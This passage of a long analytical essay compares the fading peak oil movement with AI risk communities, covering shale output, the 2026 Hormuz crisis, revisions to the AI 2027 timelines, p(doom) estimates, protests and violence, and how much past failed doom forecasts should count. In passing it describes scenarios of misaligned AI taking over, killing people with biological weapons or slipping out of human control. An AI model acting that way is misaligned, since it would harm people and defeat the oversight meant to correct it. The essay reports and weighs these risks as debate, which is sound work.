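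Shale probably played a part. Mearns was on the board, and he published his obituary for peak oil that same summer. Heinberg had noticed a year earlier that fewer people were visiting peak oil sites, though he blamed hostile press coverage. But shale was not the only reason for the loss of interest. A reader who wrote about gold and silver for financial websites said that each of his articles had drawn 10,000 to 20,000 readers in 2010 and 2011, but only a fraction of that by the end of 2012. People seem to have been losing interest in crises generally as the crash of 2008 receded. The critics' explanation and the board's are also compatible, since experts are less likely to spend their evenings writing about a decline that repeatedly fails to occur.

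### Greer on waiting for events

John Michael Greer thought the peak oil movement was effectively dead in the United States by December 2016, when he published an account of its failure on Resilience. ASPO-USA, the American branch of Campbell's association, no longer held its Washington conferences. The Post Carbon Institute had drifted into general environmentalism, along with the news site Energy Bulletin, which it had renamed Resilience. A few people carried on, including Ron Patterson, a former Oil Drum regular who ran the site Peak Oil Barrel.

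Greer thought most believers had never questioned their assumption that geology would determine how fast companies produced the remaining oil, so that prices would climb and stay high. Instead, high prices made people use less oil and made poorer sources profitable, which brought prices down again. Low prices then reversed both effects. He had published an essay on the importance of economics in April 2007, but he thought the movement was by then too invested in its predictions to listen.

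Greer thought a movement could survive failed predictions, as economists and political pundits do all the time. He put more blame on the peak oil movement's habit of waiting for events to persuade the public, which left it with no other plan when the shortage did not come. ASPO-USA opened a lobbying office in Washington with a paid director before it had secured long-term funding, because it expected politicians to need its advice soon. Transition groups wanted town councils to adopt their energy plans so that the plans would be ready when the shortage came. Books by Kunstler and Heinberg had found general readers, but nobody organised a proper campaign to follow them up.

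This explains why the organisations were so fragile, but better campaigning would not have made the forecast correct. Even if the movement had recruited millions of people by 2008, they would have seen petrol get cheaper in 2015. Greer suggested learning from the campaign for same-sex marriage, which won through years of patient work. But voters could judge that cause on its merits at any time, while the case for preparing for an oil shortage depended on the shortage arriving.

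Greer still thought the industrial age was ending. He now saw wild price swings, political turmoil and an economy "stuck in creeping dysfunction" instead of one great price rise. He had never expected a sudden collapse, so he had less to revise than most. But almost any decade would provide some evidence for this view.

### From the singularity to peak oil and back

In the 1990s the podcaster KMO believed in the singularity, a point at which machines more intelligent than people would transform the world. Writing as kmoptimal, he describes how his views changed in *I've Started Saying "The Singularity" Without Irony* (2026). In early 2007 he interviewed Dmitry Orlov for his show, heard that conventional oil had peaked in 2005, and concluded that the singularity was impossible. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did not expect machines to match human intelligence until the late 2020s, and KMO could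 not see industrial research surviving that long without cheap fuel. The financial crash of 2008 seemed to confirm this, and he describes himself at the time as "a confirmed Doomer."

He gave up the forecast of collapse because oil stayed plentiful, and he returned to the idea of the singularity because of what AI systems could do. He no longer expects it to bring paradise. He now uses the word to mean a shift of most of the thinking that runs the world from people to machines, which he believes has begun. His reasoning was consistent both times, because a collapse of industry would have stopped AI research. This weakens the suspicion that he simply needs some enormous change to look forward to. His mistake about oil is little evidence of whether he is right about AI.

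KMO now thinks the movement was largely correct that conventional oil had peaked, but "catastrophically wrong" about the consequences.

### Has American shale peaked?

Some people in the oil industry now make a similar argument. At a conference in Houston in June 2026, speakers debated whether shale had peaked. Those who think it has point partly to productivity, which has stalled since 2021, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *URTeC Speakers Debate Whether U.S. Shale Industry has Peaked* (2026). In November Clay Gaspar, who runs Devon Energy, said that "we drilled all the easy wells yesterday", according to Trapnell's *Donald Trump Issued ‘Drill, Baby, Drill’ Reality Check* (2026). The Post Carbon Institute was saying much the same in 2014.

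However, companies recover less than 10% of the oil in the rock, so even a modest improvement would add a lot of oil. Brackett said of attempts to predict when output would decline, "We've been wrong every time." Production reached a record 14.03 million barrels a day in the week ending 13 November, according to Charter'97's *The U.S. Set A New Record For Daily Oil Production* (2026).

Drillers have been slow to respond to high prices, though. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that the oil price will average $96 in 2026, up from $69 in 2025, but that American output will rise only about 1.5%. The reason may be geology, or it may be that companies remember the 2014 price crash. In *Trump and an oil shock aren't enough for Texan drillers*, McDonnell (2026) quotes a Permian chief executive who said that drilling as much as possible would be "economic suicide". It will take a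 few years of production figures to separate the two explanations.

### The Hormuz crisis as a test

Oil prices are high in 2026 because a war with Iran has restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the usual route for about a fifth of the world's oil. By May, Gulf producers had stopped producing 10.9 million barrels a day, according to the EIA, or roughly a tenth of world supply. The price peaked at $131 in September. In 2013 Staniford warned that turmoil in a large producer would probably cause a price spike one day, but his point was about politics, and the oil that Gulf producers stopped pumping is still in the ground.

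The crisis helps to test what believers said a shortage would do. Within months, by May, the Gulf had lost as much oil as the world would lose in about three and a half years if output fell by 3% a year. American diesel rose above $6 a gallon, and Xinhua's *IEA cuts 2026 global oil demand forecast* (2026) reports that in September the IEA expected world demand to be 2.5 million barrels a day lower for the year. People paid more for fuel and used less of it, but lorries kept delivering food.

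That is evidence against Savinar's idea that a shortage would soon lead to famine, but a permanent decline would be harder to cope with. Countries drew down their stocks by 507 million barrels between February and August, which they can't do indefinitely, and buyers expect supply from the Gulf to recover.

### What is left of the forecast

The claim about conventional oil has held up fairly well. KMO says output has never exceeded its 2005–06 level, while the IEA has put the peak at 2008. Either date fits Campbell and Laherrère's forecast of a decline before 2010. Depletion is one possible cause, but cheap shale oil also later discouraged companies from investing in conventional fields, and OPEC often held production back. The years from 2005 to 2008 are better evidence of depletion, because crude output hardly grew even though prices soared.

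The title *The End of Cheap Oil* has held up better than the movement the article helped to start. A barrel cost $69 in 2025, before the war, or about $35 in 1998 money, more than twice the price when the article appeared. But the forecasts of collapse depended on the article's doubt that unconventional oil could grow fast enough to offset the decline in conventional oil, and that doubt proved wrong.

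Official forecasters now discuss a peak in world oil use, but mostly because they expect demand to fall. Fortune (2025) reports that in the IEA's 2025 outlook, demand peaks around 2030 if governments carry out their stated policies. With only the policies already in force, demand keeps rising, to 113 million barrels a day by 2050, according to IEA's *Expanding the world we know*. Evans (2026) writes in *IEA* that the Iran war has not changed these main scenarios much. But the agency has added a scenario in which countries respond to the war by switching to electricity faster, and demand falls to 97 million barrels a day by 2035, as The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* explains.

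Heinberg has adjusted his definition to match. *Peak Oil for Gen Z* (Resilience, 2026), first published in 2025, defines peak oil as the highest rate of extraction before a decline caused by "either depletion of the resource or falling demand". This definition makes his forecast almost certain to come true eventually, but the effects would depend on the cause. Depletion would keep prices high for years, even without a war, whereas falling demand, for example from drivers switching to electric cars, would make oil cheap and leave the remaining producers competing for customers.

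## AI risk communities on the same points, 2000 to 2026

Organised worry about AI risk began among people who were looking forward to advanced AI. In the 1990s a few technology enthusiasts used mailing lists such as Extropians to discuss machines more intelligent than humans. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, aged 20, to build such a machine as soon as possible. Within a few years he had concluded that it would probably destroy humanity unless its makers first learned to give it the right goals. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began working on that problem instead.

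In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well, where AI became one of the main subjects. Much more money came in the mid-2010s through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, supported research groups, university courses and careers advice. AI companies also hired safety teams, so people who feared advanced AI could earn a salary at the companies building it.

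Public protest came last. In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI to campaign for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, began blocking the entrances of AI companies in 2024.

### Who joins, and how

Many of the older members came to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays on rationality or his Harry Potter fan fiction. Writing could also lead to a job. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast. OpenAI hired him about a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and he left in 2024 after a public dispute.

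Younger recruits more often start with a reading group at their university. Some then join a fellowship that pays them to do research with an experienced mentor for a few months, and apply for jobs afterwards. People who find the argument unconvincing rarely apply, so the community's forecasters are not a random sample of experts. In 2021 Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked with Kokotajlo, allowed for this by assuming that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) only around 2060.

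The best survey data come from effective altruism. In surveys by the research group Rethink Priorities in 2020 and 2022, around 70% of respondents were men and about three-quarters were white. The typical respondent was in their late twenties and had a degree. About three-quarters placed themselves left of centre, and very few right of it. They were much younger than the peak oil believers in Schneider-Mayerson's surveys, who were also mostly white men. Many respondents worked on poverty or animal welfare, so the figures describe the AI risk communities only roughly. LessWrong's own surveys in the 2010s found an even larger majority of men, and many more libertarians than conservatives. None of these surveys provides much information about the protest groups.

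### Probabilities and bets

Members often state the danger as a probability, known as "p(doom)". In 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, estimated perhaps a 20% chance that within a single year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Shlegeris counted enslavement and collateral damage, such as a major war, as well as death.

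Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes both men and finds their tone very strange. He accepts that they are sincere, but thinks most people who believed such numbers would be terrified. He also suspects that some who give these warnings enjoy imagining the apocalypse. A calm tone is poor evidence either way, because surgeons also discuss a patient's chance of dying calmly, and few people can stay frantic about the same problem for ten years.

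Some members pay little attention to p(doom). When a reader of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* asked how p(doom) had changed, a co-author replied that he thought much more about dates. In his view, the mostly bad news about governments and the mostly good technical news had roughly cancelled out.

Members also criticise each other's forecasts in public and at length. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this a chance of about 6%, but credited the company with making a prediction at all and tried to define it well enough to test.

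A pessimist who bets on the end of the world can't collect after winning, so when Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in 2017, Caplan paid first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Ignoring investment returns, the bet would be worth taking only for someone who put the chance of doom above 50%. But if Yudkowsky could earn 5% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $189 by 2030, and the threshold would fall to about 6%. The bet therefore shows that he was willing to go on record, but little about how worried he was.

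### Strain, family and savings

Wong (2025), in The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, reported that Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was not saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expected machines to do all the work by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people were still alive. Wong saw the two men and their allies becoming more fatalistic, and quoted Soares as saying "We've run out of time" to develop adequate safeguards. Soares was more fatalistic about the engineering than about the politics, though. A month later he and Yudkowsky published a book calling for an international ban.

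It is hard to tell how common such choices are, because most of the evidence comes from people who volunteered their stories. *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers only one organisation. A reply listed reasons to use a retirement account even if the world may change soon. For example, the money usually doesn't count in means tests, and creditors who win a lawsuit can't take it from a 401(k), the usual American workplace pension.

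Another forum post, *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposes that someone who sees an X% chance that AI will not have transformed the world before they retire should save X% of the normal amount. This rule probably sets the amount too low, because it doesn't account for how unpleasant it is to be poor in old age. Suppose a person has $30,000 to divide between now and an equally long retirement, earns no interest, and minds each halving of their spending equally. If they were sure to need the retirement money, they would save $15,000. With a 50% chance of needing it, the best amount is $10,000, but the rule gives $7,500.

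The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) found that American workers who feared losing their job to AI were more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their pay. They were worried about unemployment rather than extinction, and the paper suggests that some of them were already short of money, so the finding is not clear evidence of the same behaviour on a larger scale.

Expecting AGI soon can harm family life and mental health more than savings. In the thread *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person described spending two-thirds of their time in San Francisco while their wife and child lived in Boston. They would probably have settled in Boston if they still expected AGI to be 30 years away, as they had in 2019. They also felt small flashes of sadness every day. Another forum member, who within a few months had moved their AGI forecast about 20 years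 closer, likened the experience to a terminal diagnosis. They sought counselling, and antidepressants helped. They kept saving for retirement, but also gave more parties and changed career to work on AI.

Few people in these discussions mention stockpiles or remote land. In the replies to *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, a university teacher noted that their parents' four houses in a Swedish forest would be a good place to survive, but planned to keep teaching. Another reply recommended "99% business as usual" for most people. Stored food would be little use against the disaster most of them fear, so the lack of stockpiling is weak evidence of how strongly they believe that disaster will happen.

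### How the authors of *AI 2027* changed their dates

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

AI Futures Project chose 2027 for *AI 2027* because it thought that was the most likely single year, though not necessarily more likely than not. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next 16 years 5%. The most likely year would then be 2027, but the median, the date by which there is a 50% chance, would be about six years later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, complains that newspapers exaggerated the change in the project's forecasts by comparing its old most likely year with its new medians.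 It also admits that the project had not displayed the old medians prominently.

The table gives their medians, except in the last row. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. An "automated coder" is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The definition of a "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly the same, with human researchers in place of programmers.

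| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point |
| July 2025 | AGI | No new date | 2033 | Errors found in their model; a trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | No new date | Discussion with another forecaster |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario; early results from a new model |
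| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model completed |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Same model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Coding systems improved faster than expected |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways of estimating the date |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Report of faster progress at Anthropic |

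Before 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had mostly moved their AGI forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. The 2070 figure is Lifland's later guess, based on Kokotajlo's forecast of a 30% chance of AGI by 2040. Lifland's own median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 at the end of 2024.

Their move to later dates in 2025 was part of a general shift in opinion. Wiblin (2026) recalls that OpenAI's first reasoning models made very early dates popular at the start of that year, and that opinion swung back in the second half. Kokotajlo moved his median after talking to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The main argument for later dates in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) is that 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed quite possible. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*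 (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, in large part because the project now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

In 2026 they reversed direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to new measurements of how long a programming task AI systems can complete. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of this length's doubling time from five and a half months to four.

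Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also compared events with their own scenario and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario has AI beginning to take over research in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take about 32 months (21/0.65) and happen in late 2027. By August they had raised the estimate to between 70 and 90%. Some predictions had failed. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey showed no growth in public interest in AI, which they called their biggest error. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, where the technical forecasts mostly held up and the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

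Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simple formula for the automated coder. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so u − 1 is the gain over working without it. If the gain doubles every d months, the time until u reaches a target U is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo thought AI was doubling programmers' speed, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The gain, which is the factor minus one, would then rise from 1 to 19 in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. But his starting factor relied partly on what Anthropic's employees said about their own speed. A trial had measured a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, which its authors thought was too low. Starting from 1.2, the same formula gives May 2029. Starting from 2 with a doubling time of ten months,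 it gives early 2030. Kokotajlo took some comfort in three methods producing similar dates, though according to a footnote, the authors might have unconsciously chosen figures that fitted their existing views.

The largest change came on 10 November. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance by November. The model had thus been wrong about how much AI would speed up progress, the same issue that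 had led them to push their dates back in 2025.

All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give AGI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, close to Kokotajlo's estimate in January 2025. Their methods give dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods use the same few measurements from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks.

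The news spread quickly beyond the forums. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of Defense One, a military news site, that superintelligent AI might arrive within a year. Others in the field objected to how quickly people were changing their views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought anyone surprised by METR's report should have changed their mind months earlier. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, made a more basic objection. METR had measured how much AI speeds up AI research, but sceptics doubt that an excellent AI researcher would lead to a machine that beats experts at everything. That step may need data from other fields that no amount of AI research can supply. People who already held this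 view had no reason to abandon it because of the report.

The forecasters have been unusually open about their record, and they moved their dates both earlier and later as evidence came in. The forecast is still hard to score, partly because its main milestone has changed from AGI to coding to research. Since August, the forecasts have also applied only if development goes as fast as is technically possible, so if governments or companies imposed a serious slowdown, nobody could say whether the dates had been right.

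### An argument about 2028

In June 2025, while predicted dates were moving later, a LessWrong member who had joined in 2011 proposed that if life in 2028 still felt much as it did in 2025, the whole community should stop and reconsider its focus on doom. The writer's parents had lived through warnings about overpopulation and Y2K, and had come to think that people project private fears onto the world. The writer suspected that something similar, perhaps distress from infancy, made AI forecasts sound so desperate. The writer also thought that twenty years of trying to frighten people into action had exhausted many members without clearly making anyone safer.

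Most replies rejected the date. One respondent said the people they knew with fairly early timelines mostly expected AGI between 2032 and 2037, so a quiet 2028 would be little evidence against them. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose one person saw a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2028 and another saw 2%, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. If nothing happens, the observer's confidence in the first person should fall only from 50% to 45%. Another respondent suggested 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power, and progress with it, will probably slow around 2030. Others asked why anyone should wait three years to fix a problem they could already see.

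The explanation from childhood distress held up less well than the deadline. Critics pointed out that it assumed the forecasts were wrong and then explained why people believed them. Kokotajlo replied that he had sincerely thought AGI was that close, and that it was nice to have his dates moving later for once. But the worry about exhaustion had some support. One commenter knew a student who took on far too much work because of the community's sense of urgency and had a breakdown. Another recommended *When Prophecy Fails*.

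### Pauses, bans and attacks

Many groups want AI development to slow down, but they disagree about how far to go. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no company paused. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. Other organisations make smaller demands, such as greater openness from companies and more money for safety research. Their staff object when outsiders describe the whole field as a campaign for a pause.

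The forecast of November 2026 strengthened calls for a halt. Lifland and colleagues asked for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, also called for a pause and thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. But the *AI 2027* team still hopes to build superintelligence eventually. Wennerberg points out that they consider a permanent stop unrealistic, and contrasts them with the conservative writer Gregory Conti, who would give up AI as countries have given up human cloning.

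Yudkowsky's proposal is the most drastic from a prominent figure. He wrote in Time in March 2023 that governments should agree to ban large training runs and be willing to bomb a data centre used to break the ban. He meant that states should enforce a treaty, and he has repeatedly opposed violence by individuals. Critics who compare AI risk with coercive population policy usually have proposals like this in mind.

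Protesters have mostly risked their own liberty or health. Police have arrested members of Stop AI for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. Wennerberg reports that some members lived in homeless shelters after moving to Oakland for the cause, and also describes infighting and splinter groups. In September 2025, one of the group's founders went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices.

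A few people have threatened or used violence, or have been accused of it. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a report that a former member of Stop AI had threatened to hurt employees. The group said it had expelled him and warned the police. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man and accused him of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. PauseAI, whose public chat he had joined, condemned the attack. American authorities have also linked the Zizians, a small group some of whose members met through LessWrong circles, to several killings between 2022 and 2025. The dead included a landlord, a member's parents and a border patrol agent, and none of them worked in AI.

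PauseAI and Stop AI both require their members to be non-violent. Yudkowsky opposes violence for practical as well as moral reasons. He thinks superintelligence would doom everyone whichever company built it, so attacking one laboratory would not remove the danger, and only governments acting together could.

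## What past failed forecasts say about AI risk

In the last sixty years, educated people have used data and models to predict mass famine, a general computer breakdown and the end of industrial society. None of these things happened, and several writers conclude that the warning about AI deserves little credence. They argue that competent people have repeatedly started from a real technical trend and arrived at a false forecast of collapse, so competence and a real trend are not enough reason to believe the next forecast.

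### The critics

James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He lists the population bomb and peak oil among the earlier ones. He assumes the warnings about AI are false and asks only why people make them. His explanations include films about nuclear war, lost faith in governments and the large online audience for scary stories, but these would also make a true warning popular.

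One of his examples also counts against him. He cites a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million. But that figure includes only officially recorded deaths. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was closer to the truth than anyone who dismissed the warning as another panic.

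Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Yudkowsky with Ehrlich, and warns that governments acting on Ehrlich's ideas forcibly sterilised people. This overstates Ehrlich's part in those policies, but the worry about drastic remedies is reasonable. The article makes a weaker technical argument that computers mastered chess by playing a simple, bounded game against themselves millions of times, which they cannot do with the real world. A reader replied that this explains why computers mastered chess first but doesn't show that messier tasks will stay out of reach. AI systems have since become good at programming, which is much messier than chess.

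The fullest version is Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026. He begins after the First World War, when politicians and writers feared that the next war would destroy civilisation. Later generations feared nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. In his account, each fear began with a sound argument that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some experts then used much weaker assumptions to argue that it could happen within a decade or two, and journalists and activists dropped the experts' caveats. After waiting twenty or thirty years, the public lost interest.

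Landau-Taylor thinks AI fits this pattern. Stories of robot uprisings go back at least to a 1920 play, and Yudkowsky and his allies added the claim that such machines were coming soon. Landau-Taylor finds that claim badly supported. For example, in a 2020 report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed a path to advanced AI that she called relatively unrealistic, because it was simpler to analyse. He complains that graphs and calculations make such guesses look rigorous, and Recht (2026) makes the same complaint in *The Doom Franchise*.

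Ehrlich was wrong to infer that collapse would come soon because it was possible. But in the argument about AI risk, the claim that very capable systems will arrive soon is now probably the best-supported step. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, which most forecasters in the field now think was too late. There is less evidence that such systems would pursue goals nobody intended, or that people would be unable to stop them.

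### What the lists of failures leave out

A list of failed forecasts can't show how often forecasts fail, because it leaves out the successes. Such a list can also include forecasts that didn't fail. The warning about the ozone layer was correct, yet it is among the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner collected, as is global warming.

Their table marks 27 of the 88 as real risks and 33 as unsettled. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that their loose criteria sometimes let a doubtful statistical association count as proof of harm. For example, their list counts the flavouring MSG as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe. The true share of real risks may therefore be lower than 27 in 88.

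Some of the forecasts that Palladium lists as failures may also not have been failures. Smog and filthy rivers did not end civilisation, but Landau-Taylor himself notes that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up in the 1970s. Three of the fears concerned the effects of a nuclear war, which has not happened, so they remain untested. The interwar politician Stanley Baldwin was wrong that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, but it did kill about 7% of Europeans. Anyone who ignored his warning because civilisation had survived earlier wars would have been badly unprepared.

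Lewis accepts that nuclear war, unlike his other cases, was a real threat to whole societies. This exception matters more than he allows, because it means a danger can be real even if the disaster never comes. Y2K also supports both sides in part, since the fault was real and the core repairs were justified, but the forecasts of collapse were wrong.

Critics can still fairly reply that the ozone scientists warned of skin cancer and damaged crops rather than the end of society, and that nobody can point to a correct forecast of worldwide collapse. People worried about AI answer that nobody could ever cite a correct forecast of extinction, because there would be no survivors.

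Suppose 1,000 planets each face ten dangers in turn, and each danger has a 10% chance of killing everyone. About 350 planets survive all ten (1,000 × 0.9¹⁰). Historians on each of these planets can say that all ten alarms proved false, but their next danger still has a 10% chance of killing them. A record of false alarms is therefore weak evidence about extinction. It is much better evidence about famine, power cuts and oil shortages, which would have left billions of witnesses, so the earlier forecasters can't explain their failed predictions this way.

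### Has anyone missed a date?

People who worry about AI often complain, mostly fairly, that critics accuse them of crying wolf without quoting a failed prediction. Some critics cite OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay releasing its GPT-2 model, but the company was worried about misuse such as misinformation, not extinction. Others cite proposals for strict rules on systems that turned out to be harmless. Such a proposal may be a mistake, but it isn't a failed prediction, because someone can want precautions against a danger they think unlikely.

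Some forecasts did fail, though, and Yudkowsky made the clearest of them. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists several, with the caveat that it picks out bad examples. In 1999, aged about 20, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He now asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. That is reasonable for a young man's opinions, but the nanotechnology forecast resembles his current one closely enough to deserve some weight.

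In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he also expected a few programmers with little computing power to use a crucial insight to build an AI that rewrote its own code. Progress has required enormous amounts of computing power and data. In the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, and he has since become almost certain of it. Other evidence, such as slow progress in safety research, may justify the change, but he has kept his conclusion even though part of the original mechanism was wrong.

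The deadlines for several other warnings have not yet passed. Techdirt's *2024* quotes Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, as saying he was "not even sure we'll get out of this decade". According to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Yudkowsky once said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which most of them should reach in 2028.

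Forecasts that give extinction from AI a low probability are hard to refute. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist Mueller notes that people who see a 10% chance of extinction within ten years can later claim to have been "90 percent right". Ten years without extinction would count only slightly against them, because they had given that outcome a 90% chance. The problem is real, but it affects any forecast of an unlikely event. The remedy is to score forecasters on their nearer-term predictions, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did with *AI 2027*.

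Pessimists Archive asks for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong, and predicts that he never will. He has refused to say when superintelligence will arrive, so he can't miss a date or get credit for a correct one. At least one other writer who fears AI has agreed that it would be fair to accuse the movement of crying wolf if AI able to disempower humanity has not appeared by about 2035.

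### How much an alarm should count

The critics are right that the existence of an alarmed community alone is weak evidence that a danger is real. Suppose, for illustration, that such a community forms 90% of the time when a danger is real and 30% of the time when it is not. Its existence then triples the odds that the danger is real (0.9 / 0.3 = 3). Someone who started with a 5% estimate, or odds of 1 to 19, should raise it to about 14%, or odds of 3 to 19.

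The earlier failures matter because they affect the 30% estimate of how often imaginary dangers attract such a community. A person who had never heard of Ehrlich or Y2K might put that figure at only 9%. The same alarm would then multiply the odds that the danger is real by ten, raising the probability from 5% to 34%. A person who decides after reading the history that a community forms 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real should ignore the alarm and stay at 5%.

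Even this cynical reader has no reason to lower their estimate below 5%. That would make sense only if alarmed communities were less likely to form around real dangers than around imaginary ones. The history of failed alarms can justify disregarding the alarm itself as evidence, but not evidence from other sources, such as tests of AI systems. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post replying to people who dismiss AI warnings as doomsday prophecy, similarly calls the argument from past failures valid but weak.

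### Choosing the past cases

The starting estimate also depends on which past cases someone counts as similar, known as the reference class. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a record into a probability. If a forecast came true s times in n cases, the estimate for the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The table applies this rule to four possible reference classes, again only as an illustration.

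| Reference class | Came true | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| The population, Y2K and peak oil forecasts of collapse | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Palladium's popular fears before AI | 0 of 8 | 10% |
| Hansen and Tickner's alleged false alarms | 27 of 88 | 31% |
| More intelligent species replacing earlier human species | About 12 of 12 | 93% |

None of these estimates deserves much trust. With no cases, the rule gives 50%, which is far too high for most predictions of extinction. The first row does show that three failures prove little by themselves. The eight cases in the second row are not independent, since Ehrlich also helped lead the campaign about nuclear winter. The last row depends on treating evolution as engineering, and some of the species coexisted for a long time. LessWrong members call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" because each side can always respond with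 another comparison.

Freitas-Groff (2023) used reference classes more carefully. His estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and combined the classes. Most classes did not support odds of doom above 50%. But he estimated a much higher chance, between 5% and 60%, that AI would come to control the resources people now control. A critic could therefore accept a low estimate for extinction and still have good reason to worry about losing control.

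*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that AI extinction has no proper reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, but nobody has such data on superintelligent machines. If this is right, it also undermines critics who use Ehrlich's failed forecasts to gauge the danger from AI.

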